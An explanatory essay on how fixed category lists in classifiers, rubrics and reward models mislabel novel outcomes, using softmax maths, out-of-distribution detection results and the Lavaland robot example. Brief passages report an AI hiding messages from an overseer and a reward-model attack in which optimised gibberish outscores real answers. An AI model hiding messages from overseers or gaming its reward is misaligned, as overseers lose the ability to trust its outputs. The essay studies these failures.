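# Closed-world label spaces in goal and value specification

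## What is a closed label space, and where do goals contain one?

A closed label space is a fixed list of categories from which a classifier or judge must always choose. A spam filter has two, spam and not-spam, and a program that identifies the language of a text has one for each language its designers included. Most such software is harmless, but designers of AI systems also build goals on these lists. For example, they may reward a robot for reaching one type of terrain and penalise it for crossing another, or award points for each item on a rubric. The categories and features that a goal refers to make up its goal ontology. An unnamed outcome is one that fits none of the listed categories. It causes problems because the system must still use those categories to label or score it.

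### Classifiers, logits and softmax

A classifier takes an input and returns a category. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, gives the standard definition, in which the classifier always chooses from a "fixed set of output classes". The chapter opens with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, whose deliberately absurd list of animal categories includes those that belong to the Emperor, embalmed ones, mermaids, stray dogs and "others". The textbook's first example, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, has no "others" category.

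A typical classifier begins by computing a raw score, the logit, for each category. In the simplest case the logit of category $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $x$ is a list of numbers describing the input and the classifier has learned $w_k$ and $b_k$ from labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin suggest reading $w_k$ as a prototype of the category, so that the logit measures how closely the input resembles it. The softmax formula then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

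$$\text{softmax}(z_k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. In the textbook's worked example, the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.1, 0.74 and 0.01. The argmax then picks the category with the largest value, here the fifth.

The denominator sums over only the listed categories, so 0.74 is the conditional probability that the fifth category is right, given that one of the six is. Jurafsky and Martin explicitly stipulate that exactly one class is correct, but the calculation doesn't check this. An input that resembles none of the six prototypes still gets six probabilities that sum to one.

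### The closed-world assumption

Database theory calls this kind of supposition the "closed world assumption". Raymond Reiter introduced the term in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a technical report that became a book chapter in 1978. Under this assumption, a program that answers questions from stored facts treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it from the database. In Reiter's airline example, if the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the program concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, the program could conclude nothing either way.

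The method is meant to save storage, since negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones and nobody wants to store every pair of cities that a flight does not connect. But as Reiter stresses, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. It also cannot accommodate partial knowledge. If a database records that a person is in one of two cities, but not which, the program can prove neither location, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the record.

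Reiter thought the closed-world assumption was warranted in most applications. It seems reasonable for an airline, which decides which flights exist. But nobody decides what kinds of ground exist for a robot to drive over, or in what ways advice can do harm.

In the later abstract *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) listed a separate assumption called domain closure, which is that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Goals built on lists can involve either assumption, so "closed-world assumption" here means that whatever is not on the list either does not exist or is false. Machine-learning researchers often mean something else by the phrase. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), it is the assumption that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its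 training data. That assumption fails when a robot sees ordinary grass in strange light, even though grass is on its list.

### A robot that sorts terrain

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that drives to a target location. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, and she would like it to keep off the grass where it can. She builds a classifier that labels each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, and she assigns a reward of +0.1 to dirt, −0.2 to grass and +1 to the target. The robot plans the route that collects the most reward. These three numbers are a proxy reward, which is the reward that a designer writes down or a system learns, as distinct from what the designer wants. Alice also wants the robot to stay out of lava, but she has no label for lava because it never occurred to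 her that there might be any.

Her reward table has no entry for lava, so the reward for lava is undefined, not zero or a large negative number. But the robot never looks up "lava". It feeds its sensor readings to the classifier and looks up the reward for whatever label comes back. The classifier returns a label for any readings, so the combined calculation always produces a number.

Suppose a patch of lava yields logits of 1 for dirt, 0 for grass and 2 for target. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, argmax picks target, and the robot receives a reward of +1 for driving into lava. If Alice had instead weighted the three rewards by their probabilities, the reward would be about +0.67.

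Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the resulting value arbitrary, but it always lies between −0.2 and +1, whatever label the lava receives. The classifier therefore cannot penalize lava more than a lawn. A robot that plans with these rewards may drive straight into the lava, as some did in their simulations.

### Where else the list can sit

The closed list in Alice's robot is in the perception features underneath the reward, so somebody checking her three rewards would find nothing wrong with them. A closed list can also consist of features that aren't labels. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, the algorithm turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. On an abstract model of the circuit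 board, containing every feature that people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator, because the model would have unintentionally left out radio reception.

The options that designers offer to human raters can also form a closed list. Many AI systems get their goals from a reward model. People judge a sample of outcomes or responses, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and another system learns to produce outputs with high predicted scores. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an early version in which a system learns from human ratings of its actions. Chatbot raters often see two responses and pick the better one. If the form has only two buttons, the rater's click records a winner even when both responses are unacceptable.

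A human labeler can still be limited to a fixed list of labels when the learner is not. In a talk published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor describes a learner with a special output meaning "this is ambiguous". When the learner gives that output, it receives a human label, which must be 0 or 1.

Written rubrics and harm taxonomies (lists of the kinds of damage a system should avoid) fail in a slightly different way. A rubric that adds up points gives zero weight to any feature its items don't mention, rather than forcing a strange outcome into a familiar category. This is almost exactly Reiter's original assumption, because a missing entry is treated as the absence of a problem. Taylor and colleagues discuss this difficulty for an AI system that writes stories and attaches a report to help a human overseer judge them. The report could expose plagiarism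 by listing the works a story borrows from. But the system might also hide messages in its text, or commit "some third offence that we did not consider", and the researchers do not know what report format would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

The most abstract list is the set of goals that a learner considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, and infer a probability for each reward function she might have meant. Their formal definition of the problem takes "a space of possible reward functions" as given. The inferred probabilities sum to one over that space, much as softmax probabilities sum to one over a list of labels, and a goal outside the space gets no probability. The researchers count this among the method's limits, and note that if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue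 colour values, their simple linear reward functions would probably include none that represented Alice's wishes well.

Observing people more may not expose the gap. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people care about many outcomes they never get to show an attitude towards. For example, Alice may never encounter lava that she has to steer around.

### Ambiguity and novelty

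Ambiguity is easy to confuse with novelty. A case is ambiguous when it is unclear which of the listed categories, or which of several learned rules, fits it, and novel when no listed category fits.

Taylor's talk gives an example of ambiguity. A classifier learns to tell cats from everything else, but its training photographs show only house cats and dogs. When it later encounters a wild cat, one of its two answers is correct, but the training photographs don't determine which. Lava, for Alice's robot, is a case of novelty, since all three available labels (dirt, grass and target) are wrong. A person can resolve the wild cat case by choosing a label from the list, but can't resolve the lava case that way.

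The technical literature makes a similar distinction but sets the boundary differently. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to predict. It uses "ambiguity" for regions where the model cannot recover the true relation between input and label, for instance because two classes overlap, and "novelty" for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) likewise ties novelty to regions with little or no training data. Both papers define novelty by resemblance to past examples, which can mislead in either direction. Lava with a cooled brown crust may look just like dirt, while a path that is still dirt may look like nothing in the training set when lit by an orange street lamp.

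Yang and colleagues distinguish a change in how inputs look from a change in which categories are present, and they define novelty detection as finding samples that fall into no training category. This sense of novelty is the one that matters for goals, because a detector of unfamiliar appearances could flag the lamplit path and miss the crusted lava.

### How the concern entered alignment research

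Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, approached the subject through the problem of ambiguity. Soares argued in 2015 that a training set covering every dimension its designers can think of may still miss some that matter, so a safe learner would have to find those dimensions itself and ask about them. He also warned that the system could ask about irrelevant dimensions first, spending a week on wind patterns and another on elevation, and not ask whether happy-looking humans need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest.

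The 2016 MIRI agenda listed the problem first among its eight research topics, calling it "inductive ambiguity identification", a term from an earlier MIRI paper by Soares and Fallenstein. The aim was a system that detects when its training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined and consults a human only when necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the agenda, has also discussed these cases as "ambiguous inductions".

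Both discussions use the same parable. The army trains a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs, and the network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to tell bright images from dark ones because the weather differed between the two sets of pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions and concludes that the event probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues tell the story about Soviet and American tanks and credit a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. But the 1992 passage, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, is about woods with and without tanks, and it already uses the word "legend". The parable can illustrate the problem, but it isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs.

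Yudkowsky observes that a network that identifies tanks by brightness could ask its user many questions and learn nothing useful. It might show the user blank fields of intermediate brightness, be told "not a tank" each time, and end up with a more exact brightness threshold. A better question is whether the user could have meant something other than brightness.

Taylor and colleagues discuss "Knows What It Knows" learning, a framework that goes some way towards this. The learner keeps every rule that is still plausible given past data and classifies a case only when those rules agree. Otherwise, it reports that the case is ambiguous and gets a label from a human. If one rule were about tanks and another about brightness, they would disagree on a bright picture of a tank from the "dark" set, so the learner would ask for a label.

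The guarantees depend on one of the rules being correct. Alice's robot could hold a thousand rules for sorting ground into dirt, grass and target, and if all of them classified lava as target, the learner would report no ambiguity. Taylor and colleagues wrote that an ideal learner would detect when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, but they left the design of such a learner as an open problem.

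## Why does a novel outcome often get a confident familiar label?

Alice's robot must give lava some label, but it doesn't have to be confident in that label. A classifier could spread its probability evenly over dirt, grass and target when an input is new, and its designers could treat low confidence as a warning. Classifiers do tend to be less confident about novel inputs, but the difference is too small to rely on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 classifiers that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. When they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary photographs passed, on average more than 60% of novel images also passed.

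### Softmax measures relative evidence

Part of the reason lies in the softmax formula. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_k + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(z_k)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(z_j)} = \text{softmax}(z_k)$$

Suppose one patch of ground gives logits of 4 for dirt, 0 for grass and 0 for target, and another gives −2, −6 and −6. Dirt leads by 4 in both cases, so it gets the same probability, 0.965. If a logit measures how closely an input resembles a category's prototype, the first patch looks a lot like dirt, while the second looks like none of the three, though dirt is the closest match.

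Ordinary training doesn't correct this. The usual loss depends only on the softmax probability of the correct label, so shifting all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss either.

Novelty detection improves only modestly in practice when the score is the largest logit, before softmax, instead of the largest softmax probability. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends the largest logit, which would easily separate the two patches (4 against −2). *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared the two scores by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random novel image as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Switching to the largest logit raised the AUROC from 0.726 to 0.757 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and only from 0.878 to 0.883 on CIFAR-10, a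 similar set with ten categories.

One reason may be that real networks rarely produce pairs like the two patches above. In Dietterich and Guyer's networks, the weights attached to each feature summed to almost zero across the categories, because training started from small weights and kept shrinking them. Leaving aside the constants $b_k$, the logits then also sum to about zero, and weaker evidence brings them closer together. For example, logits of (4, −2, −2) give the first category a probability of 0.995. Halving the evidence gives (2, −1, −1) and lowers that probability to 0.909, which is still a confident label.

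Ambiguity is another common cause of low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show several listed objects, so more than one label fits and no single label gets high confidence. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores barely separated these photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. A threshold strict enough to catch most novel photographs would also reject many familiar scenes.

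### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence can also rise as an input becomes less like its training data. Many classifiers are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that continually scaling up almost any input makes such a network's confidence in one of its categories approach 1.

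The proof relies on the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise affine. As long as the same units stay positive, the network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant for each category. The input space therefore divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ differ between regions. The theorem's one further condition is that no region's $V$ contains two identical rows. Identical rows would mean that two categories' logits changed in exactly the same way across a whole region. Hein and colleagues think this hardly ever happens in a normally trained network.

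Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so once the line leaves one it cannot come back. There are only finitely many of them, so the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. In that last region the logit of category $j$ is $\alpha (v_j \cdot x) + a_j$, where $v_j$ is row $j$ of $V$. For almost every $x$, a single category $k$ has the steepest slope, $v_k \cdot x$, and its probability is

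$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp\left(-\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x - (a_k - a_j)\right)}$$

Each difference in slope is positive, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose that in the last region dirt has a logit of $0.2\alpha + 1$, grass has $0.1\alpha + 2$ and target has 0. At $\alpha = 1$, grass is the most likely label, with a probability of 0.65. At $\alpha = 10$, dirt and grass tie at 0.49, and at $\alpha = 100$, dirt has a probability of 0.9999. Dirt's probability approaches 1 because its logit has the steepest slope, even though the input looks no more like dirt than before.

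Real inputs rarely grow in every direction at once, but a single sensor reading can grow on its own. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the theorem to this case. The extension assumes that, in the last region, every reading affects every logit and no two categories respond identically to the reading that grows. If Alice's robot had a heat sensor, lava could push that reading far beyond anything in the training data and make the classifier more certain of a familiar label.

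Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when the researchers moved the scaled images back into that range, at least 98.7% of them still got a label with more than 95% confidence.

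Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but it only delays the effect. Training the network to be unsure about noise worked better for the digits, raising the required factor to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, but the factor stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The design of the network matters more. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which build their logits from bumps centred on the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all categories far from those examples.

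The theorem doesn't cover every modern network either. Many now include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network so that they can't grow without limit. According to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), one such layer is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from its training data. Confidence is then no longer guaranteed to keep rising, but it can still be high. For example, stable logits of (4, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.965.

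### Novelties that resemble listed categories

Novel outcomes can also lie close to the training data, where the theorem does not apply. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied such cases with CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They showed photographs of 100 species to a classifier that had labels only for 100 others. The classifier accepted a bird as one of the listed species if the highest softmax probability passed a threshold. It wrongly accepted 16.3% of the unlisted birds overall, but 44.2% of those to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9.

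The second rate has to be higher because the acceptance rule also tested confidence. Together, the two rates let us calculate the share of unlisted birds in the high-confidence group. The threshold must have been above 0.9, or the classifier would have accepted every bird in that group. All the wrongly accepted birds therefore belong to the group, which must make up 0.163/0.442, or about 37%, of the unlisted birds. Alice's robot has no threshold, and a bird classifier built the same way would give more than a third of these unlisted birds a listed name with at least 90% confidence. The same calculation gives 36% for unlisted aircraft variants and 28% for a difficult set of ImageNet categories.

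The unlisted categories in these test sets were chosen to resemble listed ones, so the figures don't apply to novelties in general. According to *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024), the more a new category resembles the training categories, the more likely a classifier is to confidently mistake it for one of them. The paper calls this problem the "familiarity trap".

Better image recognition did not remove this problem when Chen and colleagues tested two image networks on aircraft. They replaced ResNet50, an older network, with DINOv2, a larger and more capable one. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10.1% to 49.5%, but the false acceptance rate among high-confidence unknowns also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The two systems rejected different shares of known aircraft, so part of that second increase may come from a more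 lenient threshold rather than from the features.

They explain that stronger features make a classifier better at choosing among the listed categories, and that confidence measures only how clearly one of those categories outscores the others. An unlisted aircraft variant has much the same wings, engines and tail as a listed one, so a network that recognises those parts more reliably will also recognise them in the unlisted variant.

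Training may also discard the details that would distinguish a novel outcome from a familiar one. Choosing one of $K$ categories takes only about $\log_2 K$ bits, which is at most two bits for Alice's three labels. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, argues that a classifier probably discards the rest. In an experiment consistent with this, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The task had never required features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far an image's features lay from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

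Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more of these details, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on labelled examples of both the known and the novel images, an advantage that practical detectors don't have. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a difficult ImageNet test. Practical detectors did worse, because nobody can know in advance which features will distinguish an unseen novelty.

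Chen and colleagues propose a stricter test that checks whether the predicted category has enough evidence of its own, such as whether the bird lies close to training examples of that species and whether most of its nearest neighbours have the same label. With both methods adjusted to reject 41% of the known birds, the new test cut false acceptance among high-confidence unknowns from 26.1% to 19.8%. This is a real improvement, but rejecting so many known birds is a serious drawback. The researchers also acknowledge that no such test can distinguish an unknown from a listed category when their features fully overlap.

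### Detectors respond to missing features

Most of these detectors have a further weakness, which Dietterich and Guyer describe in their familiarity hypothesis. They argue that a detector based on the largest logit works mainly because novel images lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. A feature here is a number the network computes just before the logits, and it is usually large when the image contains some pattern the network has learned. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. A novel object usually activates fewer of them, so its logits are lower.

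In a network with six known CIFAR-10 categories, images from those categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for images from the other four. In another experiment, researchers blurred the objects in photographs to find out which features depended on the object rather than the background. They then broke down the change in the largest logit for 857 images of novel objects and found that features that normally signal a familiar pattern accounted for nearly all the variation. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, the loss of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by only 1.3.

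The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling known objects from novel ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

A more worrying case is an outcome that has every familiar feature plus a harmful new one. Suppose the logit for dirt is the sum of 2 points for being brown and 2 for being flat. A dirt path scores 4. Lava with a flat brown crust also scores 4 if no learned feature responds to heat. The two patches then have identical learned features, so no detector that uses only those features can tell them apart. A dirt path half-covered in leaves scores lower and may set off such a detector.

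Dietterich and Guyer describe a similar case in which a photograph contains both a familiar object and a novel one. The familiar object activates all its usual features, so the largest logit is high and the detector misses the novel object. They tested only image classifiers, but the same could happen to a model that scores text. A story with a hidden message can have all the features of a good story, so a model that had learned only those features could score it just as high.

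One suggestion is to find the objects in an image first and score each one separately. This helps only if later steps keep the scores separate. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which looks for new species and activities in images, computes the largest logit for each detected object, but one of its novelty signals averages these logits over all the objects in the image. That should work if every animal in a picture belongs to the new species, but one unfamiliar animal among nine familiar ones would lower the average only slightly.

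Training on more categories is another option. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 CIFAR-100 categories to the 10 target categories, the AUROC for detecting novel ones rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, though, so the detector was still measuring familiarity. The researchers compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens that had seen only vertical lines grew up virtually blind to horizontal ones.

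Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) looked for novelty more directly in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*. They used a network whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single linear map, and compared that map with the image. A poor match suggests that the image contains something the features don't capture. Combining this comparison with a familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. The overall gain was small, with an average AUROC of 0.953 across all their tests, against 0.938 for the best earlier method. Such a detector also can't distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty, so a puddle on the dirt path might produce the same signal as glowing lava.

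### Several models can agree on the wrong label

Another common approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. These networks usually share the same training data and labels, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. None can label something "lava" unless the designers add an output for it. Vision-language models that match an image against a finite list of descriptions are likewise limited to the descriptions on that list.

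Researchers often measure disagreement as the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one label and about 1.10 when three labels are equally likely. The table shows three ways an ensemble of three could respond to lava.

| Members' probabilities for dirt, grass and target | Entropy of average prediction | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
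|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10), (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) from all three | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

In the first row, all three members label the lava as dirt, and the ensemble gives dirt a probability of 0.90. This could easily happen with crusted lava, because all three were trained on the same pictures, in which flat brown ground is dirt. Only the second row produces an alarm. In the third row, every member is unsure, so a single network's entropy would have given a warning, but disagreement is zero.

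The third pattern is common in practice. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine sets of novel images. They compared two ways of detecting novelty, disagreement among the networks and the entropy of a single network's prediction. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, disagreement also accepted 79% of novel ones on average, compared with 62% for entropy. On a set of nature photographs, the figures were 90% and 59%. The networks were often individually unsure about novel images, which limited how much they could disagree.

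Ensembles can still help, because averaging the members' novelty scores cancels out some of their individual mistakes. The best such average in the same tests let through only 43%. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) reports that ensemble members vary more on novel data, but that this variation adds little after accounting for the members' average uncertainty.

Other results are more favourable to ensembles. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularised the method, larger ensembles of networks trained only on dog categories were less certain about pictures of other things. *probly* (2026), an ImageNet benchmark, scored each method by its epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. On this measure, ensembles clearly beat a single model at detecting novel images. The value of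 disagreement among networks therefore seems to depend a good deal on the test images and on how researchers measure that disagreement.

Members of an ensemble disagree when the training data allow it and each is confident in a different answer. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, disagreement was the best signal on one set of images, ImageNet-O, whose creators had picked novel images that a trained network labelled confidently. The researchers suggest that sharp disagreement was possible because each member was confident about these images. Engineers can also encourage disagreement during training. Earlier methods needed a separate set of unfamiliar examples for the members to disagree about, but *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't. Dietterich and Guyer think that ensembles will bring large gains only if their members learn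 different features.

Ordinary ensembles have the same trouble with inputs far from the training data as single networks do. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under conditions like those for a single network, the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks levels off as one input value grows without limit. The level it reaches depends on how much the members happen to disagree. In their experiments, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity among its members had less of this problem.

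More data about familiar categories can make disagreement among classifiers a less useful sign of novelty. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited data about the listed categories would remove almost all uncertainty about a model's parameters, yet novel objects would still exist. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that averages over many plausible classifiers got worse at detecting novelty as the training set grew. Collecting a million more photographs of dirt, grass and targets could therefore make the classifiers in an ensemble agree more about how to label lava.

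When the members do disagree, the result looks the same as ambiguity. The second row of the table could equally describe a patch of ground that is dirt, grass or target but is hard to make out. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues more broadly against adding uncertainty estimates to a finished network, on the grounds that what the training data leave open depends on which hypotheses the model can consider. The "Knows What It Knows" learner has the same limit, since it reports no uncertainty about lava if all its rules agree.

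## What happens when a planner optimises a reward built on such labels?

A planner compares many possible routes and picks the one with the highest reward. If a mislabelled patch of lava makes one route look unusually good, the planner will probably pick it. Occasional wrong labels are therefore more dangerous in planning than when a classifier only sorts photographs, where they do little harm.

### The Lavaland experiment

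Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested Alice's robot in Lavaland, a simulated grid where each cell holds one type of terrain. Alice chooses her reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot must then reach a target on a test map that is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often its route included at least one lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot has a feature that detects lava, but Alice's reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through the lava on its way to the target. In a second version, two sensors give the same readings for every cell of the training map, but on the test map the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as a target. If the reward depends on the second sensor, a robot that optimises it as written may drive to the lava because it is closer than the real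 target.

Two harder versions remove the lava feature. Each cell gives the robot 50 readings, which the simulator draws from a normal distribution specific to the cell's terrain. Alice can define her reward on the raw readings by collecting 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target and fitting a linear formula that predicts the reward from the readings. Or she can attach her rewards (+0.1, −0.2 and +1) to the labels of a classifier, as before.

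The classifier version was much harder for every method the researchers tried. They attribute this to the robot classifying each cell before valuing it, which gives it a good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. Rounding to the nearest label may add to the problem. Suppose a lava cell's readings lie just over halfway between those of dirt and those of a target. A linear formula would give it a reward of about 0.55, while a classifier would probably call it a target and award the full +1. However, the linear formula could award more than +1 to a lava cell whose readings lie beyond the target's.

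### Search makes rare errors common

Suppose the classifier misreads each lava cell as a target with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A map of 400 cells with 5% lava has 20 lava cells, and the probability that it contains at least one false target is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

On average, only one cell in 400 is lava misread as "target", so a robot that stopped at a random cell would almost never end up on one. But a planner searches the whole map for cells labelled "target", so a single misread cell is enough to lead it to lava.

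The planner heads for a lava cell mislabelled as a target whenever that gives a better route than the real target. If the map also has one real target, and each apparent target is equally likely to be the closest, a mislabelled cell is closest on about 37% of maps. A classifier that is wrong about one lava cell in 20 would therefore send the robot into lava on more than a third of its trips.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all lava looked the same, the classifier would misread either every lava cell or none, and only 5% of maps would have false targets. But each of those maps would have 20, so the robot would almost certainly go to one.

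The effect of a classification error also depends on which wrong label the classifier assigns, and an average error rate doesn't show this. If the classifier labels lava as grass, the robot mildly avoids it. If it labels lava as dirt, the robot treats it as ordinary road. The robot will cross the map to reach lava only if the classifier labels it as a target.

Search has a similar effect on reward models that score text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. They trained a language model to maximise the reward model's score, but scrambled every output into gibberish before scoring it. Random strings of tokens (word fragments) scored −3.42 on average, and answers written by GPT-5 scored +17.48. After training, the gibberish scored +43.78 on average, and all 800 samples scored higher than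 the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

The low score for random strings means that the reward model overrated only a few rare strings of gibberish, and optimisation found them. This was a deliberate attack, though, and the researchers left out the penalty that developers often use to keep a model's outputs close to ordinary text.

Search is also likely to favour unfamiliar outcomes if their scores vary more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that reward models' scores have much higher variance on data unlike their training data. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good options, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the winner's score is about 2.5 points too high if the standard deviation is 1 point, and about 7.5 points too high if it is 3 points.

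### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's written reward as evidence about her true one, which requires a model of how designers write rewards. They assume that designers have a particular map in mind and tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on that map, judged by the designers' true standards.

In their model, the reward for a route $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along the route and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Alice writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ for the training map $\tilde{M}$. The probability that her true weights are $w$ is then

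$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int_{\tilde{w}} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})\, d\tilde{w}$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count of the robot's routes on the training map when it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees Alice's reward. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in Alice as a designer. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ covers every reward she could have written, so a candidate $w$ becomes more probable only if the routes produced by Alice's reward score well under $w$ compared with those produced by the alternatives.

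For example, suppose the features count dirt, grass, target and lava cells, and a typical training route has $\tilde{\phi} = (8, 0, 1, 0)$. The lava weight is multiplied by zero, so weights of −10, 0 and +10 all fit Alice's choice equally well. The training map has no lava, so no other reward could have sent the robot through it, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ doesn't depend on the lava weight either. The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava after seeing Alice's reward as it was before.

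The planner still has to make use of that uncertainty. If lava weights of −5, 0 and +5 are equally probable, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises average reward will drive through lava as if it were harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the probabilities above and choose the route that does best in the worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

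If the three samples differ only in their lava weight, each lava cell now counts as −5, and the robot goes around it if it can.

A more cautious version takes the worst case separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of mud, another terrain that Alice forgot. One sample gives lava +5 and mud −5, and another gives the reverse. Over the whole route, the two cells add up to 0 under both samples, so the route looks harmless. Under the stepwise version, each cell counts as −5, for a total of −10. The stepwise version was substantially more robust. The researchers suggest this is because the whole-route version needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

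Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward can change which option looks safest. If standing still is worth 0 under every sample, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is. Measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training routes worked best in the researchers' tests, and it makes the robot fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training.

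### Where the remedy works and where it fails

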